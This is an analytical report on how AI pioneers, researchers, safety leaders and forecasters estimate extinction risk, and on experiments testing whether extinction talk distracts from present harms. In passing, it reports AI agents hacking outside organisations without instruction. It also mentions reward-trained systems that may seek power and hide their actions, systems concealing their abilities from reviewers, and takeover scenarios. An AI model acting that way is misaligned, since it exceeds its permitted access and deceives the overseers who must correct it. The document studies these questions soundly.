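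Hinton asks for less than either of them. He doesn't expect AI development to stop, and he thinks people should not refuse to use AI when it offers so much to science and medicine, according to the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026). He would make developers prove that an advanced system is safe before they release it, as drug companies must, and he thinks governments may have only a year or two left to prepare. *By 2027 we could witness a Chernobyl of artificial intelligence* (Williams, 2026) summarises a Guardian interview in which Hinton said AI could cause a large accident within the next year, such as a temporary blackout of power grids or financial systems. He puts the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, but told CNN that anyone who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

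| Person and role | Latest estimate or statement on extinction | Harm they put first | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, neural-network pioneer | 10–20%, in Axios (September 2026) | Loss of control, though he also calls bias and discrimination urgent | Proof of safety before release |
| Yoshua Bengio, neural-network pioneer | About 20% for a catastrophic outcome (2023) | Loss of control, together with other harms | International regulation |
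| Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI | Above 90% unless governments act (2025) | Extinction | A worldwide ban on developing superintelligence |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI Foundation board | "High risk" of takeover within three years, in Wells (November 2026) | Loss of control | No better training methods until security improves |
| Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Resolution | About 50% that everyone dies (October 2026) | Extinction | A pause now |
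| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% that things go "really, really badly" (September 2025) | Biological weapons and extinction, unranked | A coordinated slowdown |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | Large enough to take seriously (October 2025) | Signed the 2023 statement on extinction | Backs Amodei's call to slow down |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | Above zero (2024) | Signed the 2023 statement on extinction | Careful research on the risk |
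| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | Below 0.01% (2024) | Control of AI by a few companies | Open models, and rules for uses of AI rather than research |
| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist | Does not expect AI to kill everyone (September 2026) | Misinformation and other near-term harms | Strict regulation |
| Arvind Narayanan, Princeton computer scientist | No estimate; calls the risk "speculative" (2025) | Inequality, surveillance and weaker democracy | Resilience |
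| Timnit Gebru, Distributed AI Research Institute | "Magical machine gods don't exist" (November 2026) | Exploited workers, data theft and faulty products | Transparency and liability for companies |

The figures for Bengio, Hassabis and LeCun are two or three years old and may not reflect their current views, because AI has changed so much since then. Altman and Hassabis signed the 2023 statement, but that does not show that they rank extinction above other dangers from AI.

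### Why the estimates cannot be lined up

People who give a p(doom) often have different outcomes in mind. Some mean that every human dies, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control that people survive. Amodei's 25% covers anything he would call going really badly. Evan Hubinger, who works for him, gave a figure of over 10% after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, but it covers only human extinction within the next decade, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The two figures therefore don't necessarily show a disagreement. Christiano's two estimates from 2023 also cover different outcomes, with 20% for most people dying and 46% for an irreversibly ruined future.

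Hinton has given very different figures for what sounds like the same risk. In 2024 he said his own judgement was that the existential threat was above 50%. He has also said that if he were advising governments, he would tell them there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years, a figure that allows for the views of other well-informed people who are less worried. MIRI quotes both remarks. The commentator Andrew Doyle cites Hinton's estimate as 10% to 20% over 30 years. Someone who saw only the figures from 2024 and 2026 might wrongly conclude that Hinton had become less worried.

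Old estimates also depend on old forecasts of progress. Bengio reached his 20% in 2023 partly by estimating a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade, and a more than 50% chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying 50% by 50% gives 25%, close to his answer. Someone who accepts his second figure but now thinks human-level AI is almost certain within a decade would put the risk above 50%. Bengio's total also includes deliberate misuse of AI, whereas Christiano's definition of a takeover requires AI systems that nobody can stop.

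Irving's 50% and Christiano's "high risk" are estimates of different events. Irving estimates the chance that everyone dies, and gives no date, while Christiano estimates the chance that AI takes control by late 2029, whether or not it kills anybody. Christiano added that a takeover within three years would be "something like a coin flip" if companies built AI as fast as they could.

The published figures are not enough to tell whether Christiano or Irving is more pessimistic, because comparing them requires assumptions that neither man has made. Suppose that half of all takeovers would kill everyone. Christiano's coin flip then becomes a 25% chance of extinction from takeovers in the next three years. If Irving's 50% covers ten years, with the same risk in each year, the risk in the first three is about 19%, so Christiano is slightly more worried about the near future. If it covers thirty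 years, the risk in the first three falls to about 7%, and Christiano is far more worried. But if only one takeover in five would kill everyone, Christiano's figure drops to 10%, which is lower than Irving's on the ten-year assumption.

They also make different assumptions about what people will do. Christiano's estimate of even odds applies to the fastest possible development. He hopes governments will slow it down, though he thinks the risk would still be "exceptionally high" if they did. Irving has elsewhere put the chance of death at 50% if somebody builds superintelligence. Unless he is sure somebody will, his overall estimate should be lower.

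Christiano gave two more figures that month, both for the next year. He told Patel that the risk of a takeover was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He was giving an order of magnitude, though headline writers turned it into "about 10%". At the lectures, he said there was "maybe 20 percent" chance that misaligned AI would stop people from going about life normally, because they were dead or enslaved or had suffered collateral damage (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*). The second figure can be consistent with the first, even though it is higher, because AI could do enormous damage in a failed takeover attempt.

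Even Yudkowsky, the most pessimistic person in the table, objects to false precision. Hinton once said that Yudkowsky was 99.999% confident of disaster, and the If Anyone Builds It website corrects him, calling that "an insane degree of confidence". It also criticizes people in Silicon Valley for trading these numbers like baseball cards. The estimates are most useful for tracking how one person's views change over time, provided that the question stays the same. They are a poor way to rank people and an even poorer guide to what each person wants done.

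### The same fear, different priorities

Bengio warns that AI could drive humanity extinct. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which covers criminal misuse, unreliable systems and effects on jobs as well as loss of control. The report's 2026 edition concluded that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control, as Axios notes. In *Podcast with Yoshua Bengio*, an interview from about 2024, he called AI ethics versus AI safety a false choice and argued that good regulation would help with all kinds of risk.

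Bengio treats some risks differently from others, though. In the same interview, he said that building machines that are superior to people and "not attached to what we want, but what they want" should be a crime, like cloning humans. The *Podcast with Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are Playing Dice* takes its title from his remark that such work is "playing dice with humanity's future". A regulator could do what Bengio wants about fraud or unreliable products without adopting that ban, and would still have to decide separately what to do about extinction risk.

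Marcus does not expect extinction any time soon but still wants strict rules. He told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that AI products should pass a safety review before wide release, like the one US regulators conduct for drugs. Altman, who testified beside him, proposed an agency to license the most capable systems. Hinton's 2026 proposal resembles Marcus's in putting the burden on companies to show that their products are safe.

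People with different estimates of extinction risk can support the same agency to review AI systems but disagree about what a company has to show. A reviewer worried about misinformation could test how often a chatbot invents facts. One worried about takeover would have to find out whether a system was hiding its abilities, which nobody can yet do reliably. If the law required proof that a system could never take control, the most advanced models might never pass, and the review would become a ban in practice.

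Company leaders who fear a catastrophe from AI are still building it. Amodei has warned investors that criminals could use AI to make biological weapons and that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, but investors still bought Anthropic's shares (Kennedy, 2026, *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*). Kennedy also links to a Channel 4 News report that Altman and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's call to slow down. Altman told Axios that models were becoming superhuman in many ways and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". Amodei, who estimates the risk at 25%, and LeCun, who puts it close to zero and thinks extinction is less likely than a nuclear holocaust, both run AI companies.

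Wilkins thinks Christiano's position undermines his warning, and asks why people who believe their company's products could end humanity don't spend every waking hour ripping out the wires. Christiano has not defended OpenAI's record. Gibbs (2026) reports in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* that when Christiano joined the board, he wrote that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He also said that taking the seat was neither a particular endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. Wilkins's objection would be decisive if Christiano could stop the work by leaving. If OpenAI would carry on without him, he may do more good on the board's safety committee, though the public can't easily check whether he has changed any decision there.

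### What moved them

Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the New York Times that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. He had also come to think that digital systems might learn better than brains, because thousands of copies of one model can each train on different data and share what they learn.

Bengio changed his mind in the same months, after ChatGPT appeared, and also because the technology had advanced faster than he expected. He says he then asked people to convince him that he needn't worry, because he would be much happier, but nobody did. Their failure is some evidence that the worry is serious, but it doesn't show that 20% is the right figure.

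Christiano was worried long before 2026, but he used to expect more time. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano*, an earlier interview, describes his "relatively modest timelines" for advanced AI as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. In November 2026 he put the chance of superintelligence arriving within a year at about one in three if companies did not slow down. The two forecasts may not refer to exactly the same kind of system, but that probably doesn't explain such a large change. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he had also long believed that AI would improve fairly gradually and that people would make it safe.

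Christiano's reasons again included the speed of progress. He pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month, and to AI's growing ability to do AI research. His other reason was how the systems behaved. Companies train them by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and theorists had long warned that this might teach AI to seek power and hide what it had done. Christiano said recent incidents had shown that this possibility was more than theoretical, according to *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

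That July, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their own AI agents had hacked outside organisations without being explicitly told to, according to *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* (Nichols, 2026). Such cases are better evidence about AI's motives than a mathematical proof, which shows only what a system can do. But an agent that breaks into a computer to finish a task is still very different from one that wants to govern the world.

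The Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman left mathematics for AI safety, but this was not much of a change of mind. He had already co-written a paper in 2025 about "omnicidal" futures, in which AI kills all or almost all of humanity. Gowers says Tsimerman moved because he was very worried about AI and because he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed. He told Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* that AI would "very shortly" become "robustly superhuman" at what professional mathematicians do. He might have left mathematics for the second reason alone, even if he had thought AI was safe, so his move is weaker evidence for the extinction argument than it first appears.

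He took leave from the University of Toronto to join OpenAI because he thought an AI laboratory was the best place to work on safety. He would support a complete pause in AI development but doubts it will happen, and he welcomed a letter in which employees of AI companies asked for the means to pause or slow development. According to Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, his Mathematical AI Safety Institute plans to bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester, with an initial $10 million from Coefficient Giving. The institute also aims to develop reliable methods for measuring AI's risks, which would give people a better basis than gut feeling for comparing them.

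Narayanan and Kapoor now write about the longer term, without having come to fear extinction. Their book *AI Snake Oil* was mostly about products that did not work as advertised, while their later essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, covers the coming decades. They presented the essay as an alternative to the belief that AI will become a superintelligence, which they thought was distorting policy. This required them to make their own predictions about jobs, institutions and control. Their priorities now overlap more with those of people who study the long-term future, but they still reject p(doom) as a basis for policy.

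It is harder to find anyone in the table who has become less worried. The closest case is Bengio, who told Fortune in January 2026 that he had grown much more optimistic over the previous year. He credited research at LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, on AI that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. He was more hopeful about a solution, but that doesn't mean he thought the systems companies are building now are safe. The record may also underrepresent people who became less worried, because a famous scientist who quietly stops worrying is less likely to make headlines than one who becomes alarmed.

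Hinton became slightly more optimistic about politics in October 2026, after he attended a private briefing for US senators, though he said the senators who came were the ones who already cared about the risk.

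## What surveys of researchers and forecasters show

Hinton, Christiano and the others in the table above are well known partly because of what they say about AI, so their opinions are a poor guide to what most researchers think. Surveys can reach thousands of researchers who never give interviews. But people cite one large survey to show that researchers fear extinction, and another to show that they don't.

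### A probability and a worry

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, led the group's *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which 2,778 AI researchers answered that October. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the median answer was 5% when researchers were asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". This means half the researchers gave 5% or more. Headlines in January 2024 turned this into a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

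A team at University College London asked researchers a different question in June and July 2024: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 free-text answers by hand into about 50 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 10.6% named malicious use, 9.9% misuse, 8.8% misinformation and 7.1% lost jobs. Existential risk came sixteenth, with 3.4%, or about 126 people.

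Both results could come from the same people. Imagine 100 researchers who answer both questions like this:

| Researchers | Probability each gives for extinction or similar | Greatest worry each names |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1% | Misinformation, hype or bias |
| 30 | 5% | Malicious use or misuse |
| 33 | 30% | Jobs, misuse or the power of companies |
| 4 | 30% | Alignment and control |
| 3 | 90% | Existential risk |

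The median estimate of the chance of extinction among the hundred people is 5%, yet only three of them name existential risk. Someone can believe that extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening and may have hurt people they know.

The mean is harder to reconcile than the median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who received this version of the question, close to the invented group's 15.6%. Because the median was 5%, the lower half contributed at most 2.5 points to the real mean, so the upper half must have averaged at least 27%. It is strange for people who see a one-in-four chance of such an outcome to say that something else worries them more.

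Several explanations are possible. The AI Impacts question set no deadline, so some respondents may have been thinking of the distant future. It also covered outcomes in which people survive but are disempowered. Many respondents had hardly thought about the subject and may have given a number without being worried. The UCL team surveyed a different group of researchers, who might have given lower numbers.

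The 3% also depends on how the UCL team divided up the answers, with Karanam doing most of the sorting. "Alignment and control" was a separate category, with 4.0%. Others covered advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these add up to 12%, which is more than the share for malicious use. But 12% is an upper limit, because the same answer could count more than once and many people who worry about alignment are not thinking of extinction. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, grants that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about controlling future AI. Merging categories would also raise the figure for misuse, as nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

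The UCL results are also weak evidence for the present-harms-first view. Only 4.5% of researchers named bias, 4.0% privacy and 3.8% inequality. If the 3.4% figure meant that researchers dismiss extinction, the 4.5% figure would mean that they dismiss bias. Karanam also notes that few respondents who wrote about misuse gave a specific example. A researcher who feared that terrorists would design a virus could have ended up in the same category as one who feared fake reviews, though only the virus is a catastrophic risk.

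DailyAI reports that 86% of the researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey were concerned about deepfakes. Between 37.8% and 51.4%, depending on the question's wording, also saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

### Who answered, and who refused

| | AI Impacts | University College London |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | October 2023 | 20 June to 22 July 2024 |
| People eligible | Authors at six leading AI conferences and journals | Authors of AI-related papers in an online archive, 2020 to early 2024 |
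| Invitations | About 20,000 | 99,516 |
| Responses analysed | 2,778 (about 15%) | 4,260 (about 4%) |
| Payment | $50 | None |

The two groups of authors partly overlap. AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach at its six venues, which mostly publish people who develop AI methods. The UCL team chose authors at random from an archive that also includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, one of the *Stochastic Parrots* co-authors, complained that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. AI Impacts had invited her, but she did not take part because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspects that surveys like this attract junior researchers and people keen to be heard.

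Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read AI Impacts' questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American that many came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". To answer some of them, people had to assume that somebody would eventually build a machine that outperforms humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents had analysed the risk carefully, and wanted funders to pay for research that did. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, answered but regretted it because the questions didn't include any explanation of how AI would cause extinction.

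Critics also point out that AI Impacts has received funding from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, many of whom consider extinction from AI a leading danger. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting extinction, and that her colleagues disagreed with one another more than outsiders thought.

If sceptics decline to take part, as Dietterich did, the remaining answers will look too gloomy. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that this cannot explain the 5% median. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. Grace also found a median of 5% among researchers who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines.

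That is a good answer to the charge that the result came from people who were already very worried about AI. It also partly confirms what Dietterich said about careful analysis, since people who could barely remember considering the question gave the same median as everyone else. Perhaps many people write 5% when they think something is unlikely but don't want to rule it out. Grace doubts this, because someone who meant a tiny fraction of a percent would more naturally write 0% or 1%. She also cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers showed one group examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked for odds in the form "one in X". That group gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower than usual. Nobody seems to have repeated the finding, she says, but until somebody tries, there is little reason to treat 5% as a precise measurement of anyone's belief.

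AI Impacts worded the question in several ways, and the answers give another reason for caution. When researchers estimated the chance that a failure to control AI would cause extinction or something similar, the median was 10%. When other researchers estimated the chance that AI advances of any kind would do so, the median was 5%. A failure to control AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all of them combined. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the result suggests that mentioning a cause makes the outcome seem more likely. Grace accepts that experts' forecasts are inconsistent and should be treated as rough estimates, and that it is unclear how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction.

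O'Donovan and colleagues object more broadly that asking researchers for forecasts treats them as if they had special access to the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. An open question avoids this, and avoids suggesting extinction to respondents. But its results depend more on the judgement of whoever sorts the answers, and they cannot distinguish a person who thinks extinction is impossible from one who thinks it is the second-greatest worry.

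Grace has criticized the UCL survey in turn. She says that its response rate was 4%, that the team reported no effort to reduce or measure bias from people who did not reply, that it was not transparent about how it chose people to survey, and that it discarded 20% of completed questionnaires. The team gives the response rate as 7.6%, but that counts all 7,595 people who started. Of the 5,318 who finished, it analysed the 4,260 who had also ticked a consent box. The low response rate is a fair criticism. The complaint about transparency is less convincing now, because the team explains in the 2026 paper how it collected 165,226 authors' names and randomly selected people to invite. The team also acknowledges there that people who like answering such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

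Neither response rate is high enough to rule out a large bias. AI Impacts got replies from about one in seven of the people it invited, and compared them with those who did not reply. Women took part at about two thirds of the overall rate and generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had been undergraduates in Asia also took part less often, but gave higher estimates of the risk. These checks suggest that bias by sex or region was small, but they can't show whether the people who didn't reply had different opinions for other reasons.

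### What researchers think now

Both surveys are old by the standards of the field. The UCL team collected its answers before AI had proved any famous conjecture and before companies had reported that their own AI agents had hacked outside organisations.

Researchers have not necessarily become more afraid since then. AI Impacts found that between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers' forecasts of human-level AI moved one to five decades earlier, but their median estimate of extinction risk stayed at 5%, the same figure AI Impacts had obtained in 2016 for extremely bad outcomes. It is not known whether researchers' risk estimates have remained as stable after the much larger advances of 2025 and 2026.

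AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and the results could have shown the start of any change. *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025) asked an online forum for newer figures, and Grace replied on 30 July that the results should be out soon. The FAQ still listed them as "coming soon" in June 2026, and AI Impacts does not appear to have published them by early December.

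In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This finding is about policy, so it cannot be compared directly with either the 5% or the 3%. A researcher could want a slowdown because of extinction, cyberattacks or unemployment.

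### Tools or agents

A smaller survey helps explain why researchers disagree. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people with training or work experience in machine learning how much they agreed with nine statements and how well they knew certain technical terms.

The answers tended to form two patterns. People who expected future AI systems to be "tools without their own goals or drives" were more likely to think that somebody could always switch them off and that others exaggerated the catastrophic risks. They also tended to want advanced AI sooner. People who expected AI to develop a drive to preserve itself were more likely to think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field calls these outlooks "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". They resemble the positions of Narayanan and Kapoor and of MIRI,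 respectively. But the patterns are correlations, some fairly weak, so many people may hold a mixture of the two outlooks.

Field found that 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks were generally overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the group must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since a person may think that a 20% chance of catastrophe is an exaggeration and that a 1% chance still deserves serious work.

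Field also found that many experts did not know basic AI safety terms. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. The term refers to the idea behind MIRI's argument that systems with very different goals would all have reasons to seek power. (Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of the term, which is too low.) Experts who knew such terms tended to be more concerned. Of those who knew about "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought we could always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

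Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it. The data would also fit another explanation, that people who are already worried read about the problem. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was also modest, at −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Field also had people read a short, randomly assigned text, which barely changed their opinions, whether it was a warning about superintelligence or an ordinary news article. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, the warnings should have had more effect, though one short text is a weak test and only 87 people reached the last third of the questionnaire.

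The sample may overrepresent people who worry about AI. About 10% of the people Field emailed responded, and most of the safety researchers who did came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study. Safety researchers made up only 9% of respondents, but they knew the safety terms much better than the others and were much more worried, so they could account for some of the correlation between knowing the terms and being worried.

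### What safety leaders would fund

People who work on existential risk give far higher estimates. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit for leaders in that field asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

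Most of these people had chosen their careers because they thought the risk was high, so their high estimate is unsurprising. The question also did not mention AI. One respondent said most of the danger of full extinction came from later effects, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapsed. Another put extinction itself below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment might not make the future bad. For these reasons, the 25% is not a p(doom) and is not usefully comparable to the AI Impacts figure, which is a fifth as large.

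The organisers also asked respondents whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into each of several problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The average for takeovers by people using AI, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship, was +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. The average for takeover by misaligned AI, the traditional concern of people who put extinction first, was −0.14. Respondents who expected AI to be able to do most jobs by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected this later wanted less.

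The leaders, who were selected for their fear of extinction, mostly wanted to expand work on politics and institutions. When they chose up to three fields that most needed significantly more money or people, advocacy, policy and governance, corporate campaigns, and US-China relations ranked near the top. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14.

They may still have ranked misaligned AI first. The organisers had asked about changes from the current level of effort, and a person can think that a problem is the most important in the world and also that it already gets enough of the community's attention. The wording was also ambiguous. Some people may have imagined a fixed budget, in which more for one problem means less for another, and others may have wanted everything to grow. A critic of the exercise said that the organisers had invited people partly for their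 agreement with one circle's ideas, and that widely read memos shared before the event had promoted concern about human takeovers. An organiser replied that many people had probably answered before they read the memos. The critic's concern still makes it risky to treat the answers as 59 independent opinions.

### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from 19 May to 10 June 2026 of AI experts, superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) and members of the public. The survey covered harms of very different sizes, which makes it more useful for understanding this disagreement than a single estimate of extinction risk.

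The smallest disaster was one in which AI caused at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance of this by 2050 at 62%, and the median superforecaster at 70%. Both groups saw an even chance that, if it did happen, it would be by 2035, so the chance of it happening by then is roughly 31% for the experts and 35% for the superforecasters. They most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, and next most often military systems.

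The largest was a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. With today's population that would be over 820 million people. The experts estimated its probability in two imagined worlds:

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If AI progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow world, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. By late 2026, AI was already well beyond a capable assistant in mathematics, though not in physical work, so the experts' estimates for the rapid world now deserve more attention than when the institute collected them. In that world, the median expert also put the chance of a catastrophe this large from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and attributed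 about two thirds of that risk to AI, compared with about 30% of the risk in the slow world.

These results give some support to people who rank extinction first, because the experts thought AI could become the largest source of catastrophic risk. But such a catastrophe could leave up to 90% of humanity alive, and the estimates cannot be converted into a chance of extinction. They also omit an AI takeover that killed few people, which Christiano would count as a disaster.

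The experts also forecast harms of the kind that worry people who put institutions first. They gave about a 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress were rapid. They expected reported cybercrime losses in the United States to reach $70 billion in 2031 with rapid progress and $46 billion with slow progress. All these forecasts rise when AI improves faster. Taken at face value, they are a reason to worry more about catastrophe, democracy and fraud, but they are not enough to decide which should get the next grant.

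Superforecasters earned their name by predicting events that happen often enough for someone to check the results. Nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes, and skill at forecasting elections or wars may not carry over. The forecasts for smaller disasters will be easier to test, since many should come true or fail within ten years.

### What nobody has measured

Respondents in every group were to some extent self-selected. Busy or hostile researchers ignored the AI Impacts and UCL surveys, the summit attracted people who were already worried, and forecasting panels depend on people willing to estimate the probability of disasters. Self-selection can have a large effect on the results. When the audience at a public event at Harvard answered a version of AI Impacts' extinction question, the median was around 50%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public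 Event*. That was ten times the researchers' median, though the event took place more than two years later and the wording had changed slightly.

Better samples would measure people's beliefs more accurately, but they would not show whether those beliefs are right or how much any law or research programme would reduce the risk. The expected-value argument for putting extinction first depends on the size of that reduction.

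These surveys also measure different parts of what people mean by saying a risk "comes first". AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely outcomes were. The UCL team asked what worried people most, and the summit's organisers asked where a small community should spend more. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a study that came closer to the whole question, in which 272 specialists from 37 countries set priorities among AI risks and considered who should deal with them. But none of these surveys had a random sample of AI researchers divide a fixed budget between preventing extinction, reducing present harms and building institutions.

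A survey that asked researchers to divide a budget among AI risks could also ask them for a probability of disaster and their greatest worry. The most interesting answers would come from researchers like the 33 in the invented group who see a 30% chance of disaster but name something else as their greatest worry. If they spent most of the budget on preventing extinction, their answers to the UCL question would not have shown their real priority. If they spent it on jobs and misuse, then a high p(doom) would matter much less to how researchers rank the risks than either side assumes.

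## Whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms

Money spent on preventing extinction cannot also pay for an audit of hiring software, and many people who put present harms first think attention is limited in the same way. In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", according to *Big bang, low bar*, an article that responds to it. That October, Joy Buolamwini said that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Both describe crowding out, in which attention to one risk reduces the attention or resources that another receives.

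### What the claim predicts

Talk of extinction crowds out present harms only if those harms would get more attention without it. Suppose a newspaper used to run 10 stories about AI a month, 8 of them on present harms, and now runs 30, with 15 on present harms. The share has fallen from 80% to 50%, but the number has nearly doubled. Extinction stories have crowded out coverage of present harms only if the paper would otherwise have run more than 15 stories on them.

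Warnings about extinction could reduce public concern about present harms, news coverage of them, the time lawmakers give them, or the money available for them. Public concern has no fixed limit, since a person can start to worry about extinction without worrying less about fraud. News coverage, lawmakers' time and money are more limited, because a front page has room for only a few stories, a committee can hold only so many hearings, and a foundation can spend each dollar only once. But a hearing on superintelligence might replace one on farm subsidies rather than one on biased software. Warnings might also persuade lawmakers to spend more time on all kinds of AI.

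Some critics add that companies encourage the distraction on purpose, but warnings of extinction could distract people whatever the motive behind them. Yudkowsky has made the opposite complaint, that smaller, present-day problems derailed the effort to stop AI from killing everyone.

### Three experiments with headlines

The best evidence is about public concern. The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, describe three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June, all through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They balanced each sample by gender and ideology, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Nobody took part twice.

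Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about AI's present dangers, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group saw no headlines. To keep the tone consistent across topics, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

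In February, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various harms and benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question might mix up likelihood and impact, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In June they asked all three questions.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. If people had only a fixed amount of concern, their ratings of present harms should have fallen.

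| What people rated about present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change due to extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| AI's capability of causing them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability of causing them | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
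| Likelihood within ten years | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happened | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happened | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference so large. The adjustment is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and about three of them would pass the usual 0.05 threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

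Six of the seven changes are rises, including the only one that passes the threshold. The seventh, a fall of 0.42 points in May, narrowly missed it. The same question produced a small rise in June, when there were more participants. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the June result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. The simple average of the May and June changes is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale.

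The experiments are good evidence against a large drop in concern, but they don't rule out a very small one. The paper's title slightly overstates this result, while its text reports only that there is no "consistent evidence" that talk of existential risk distracts people.

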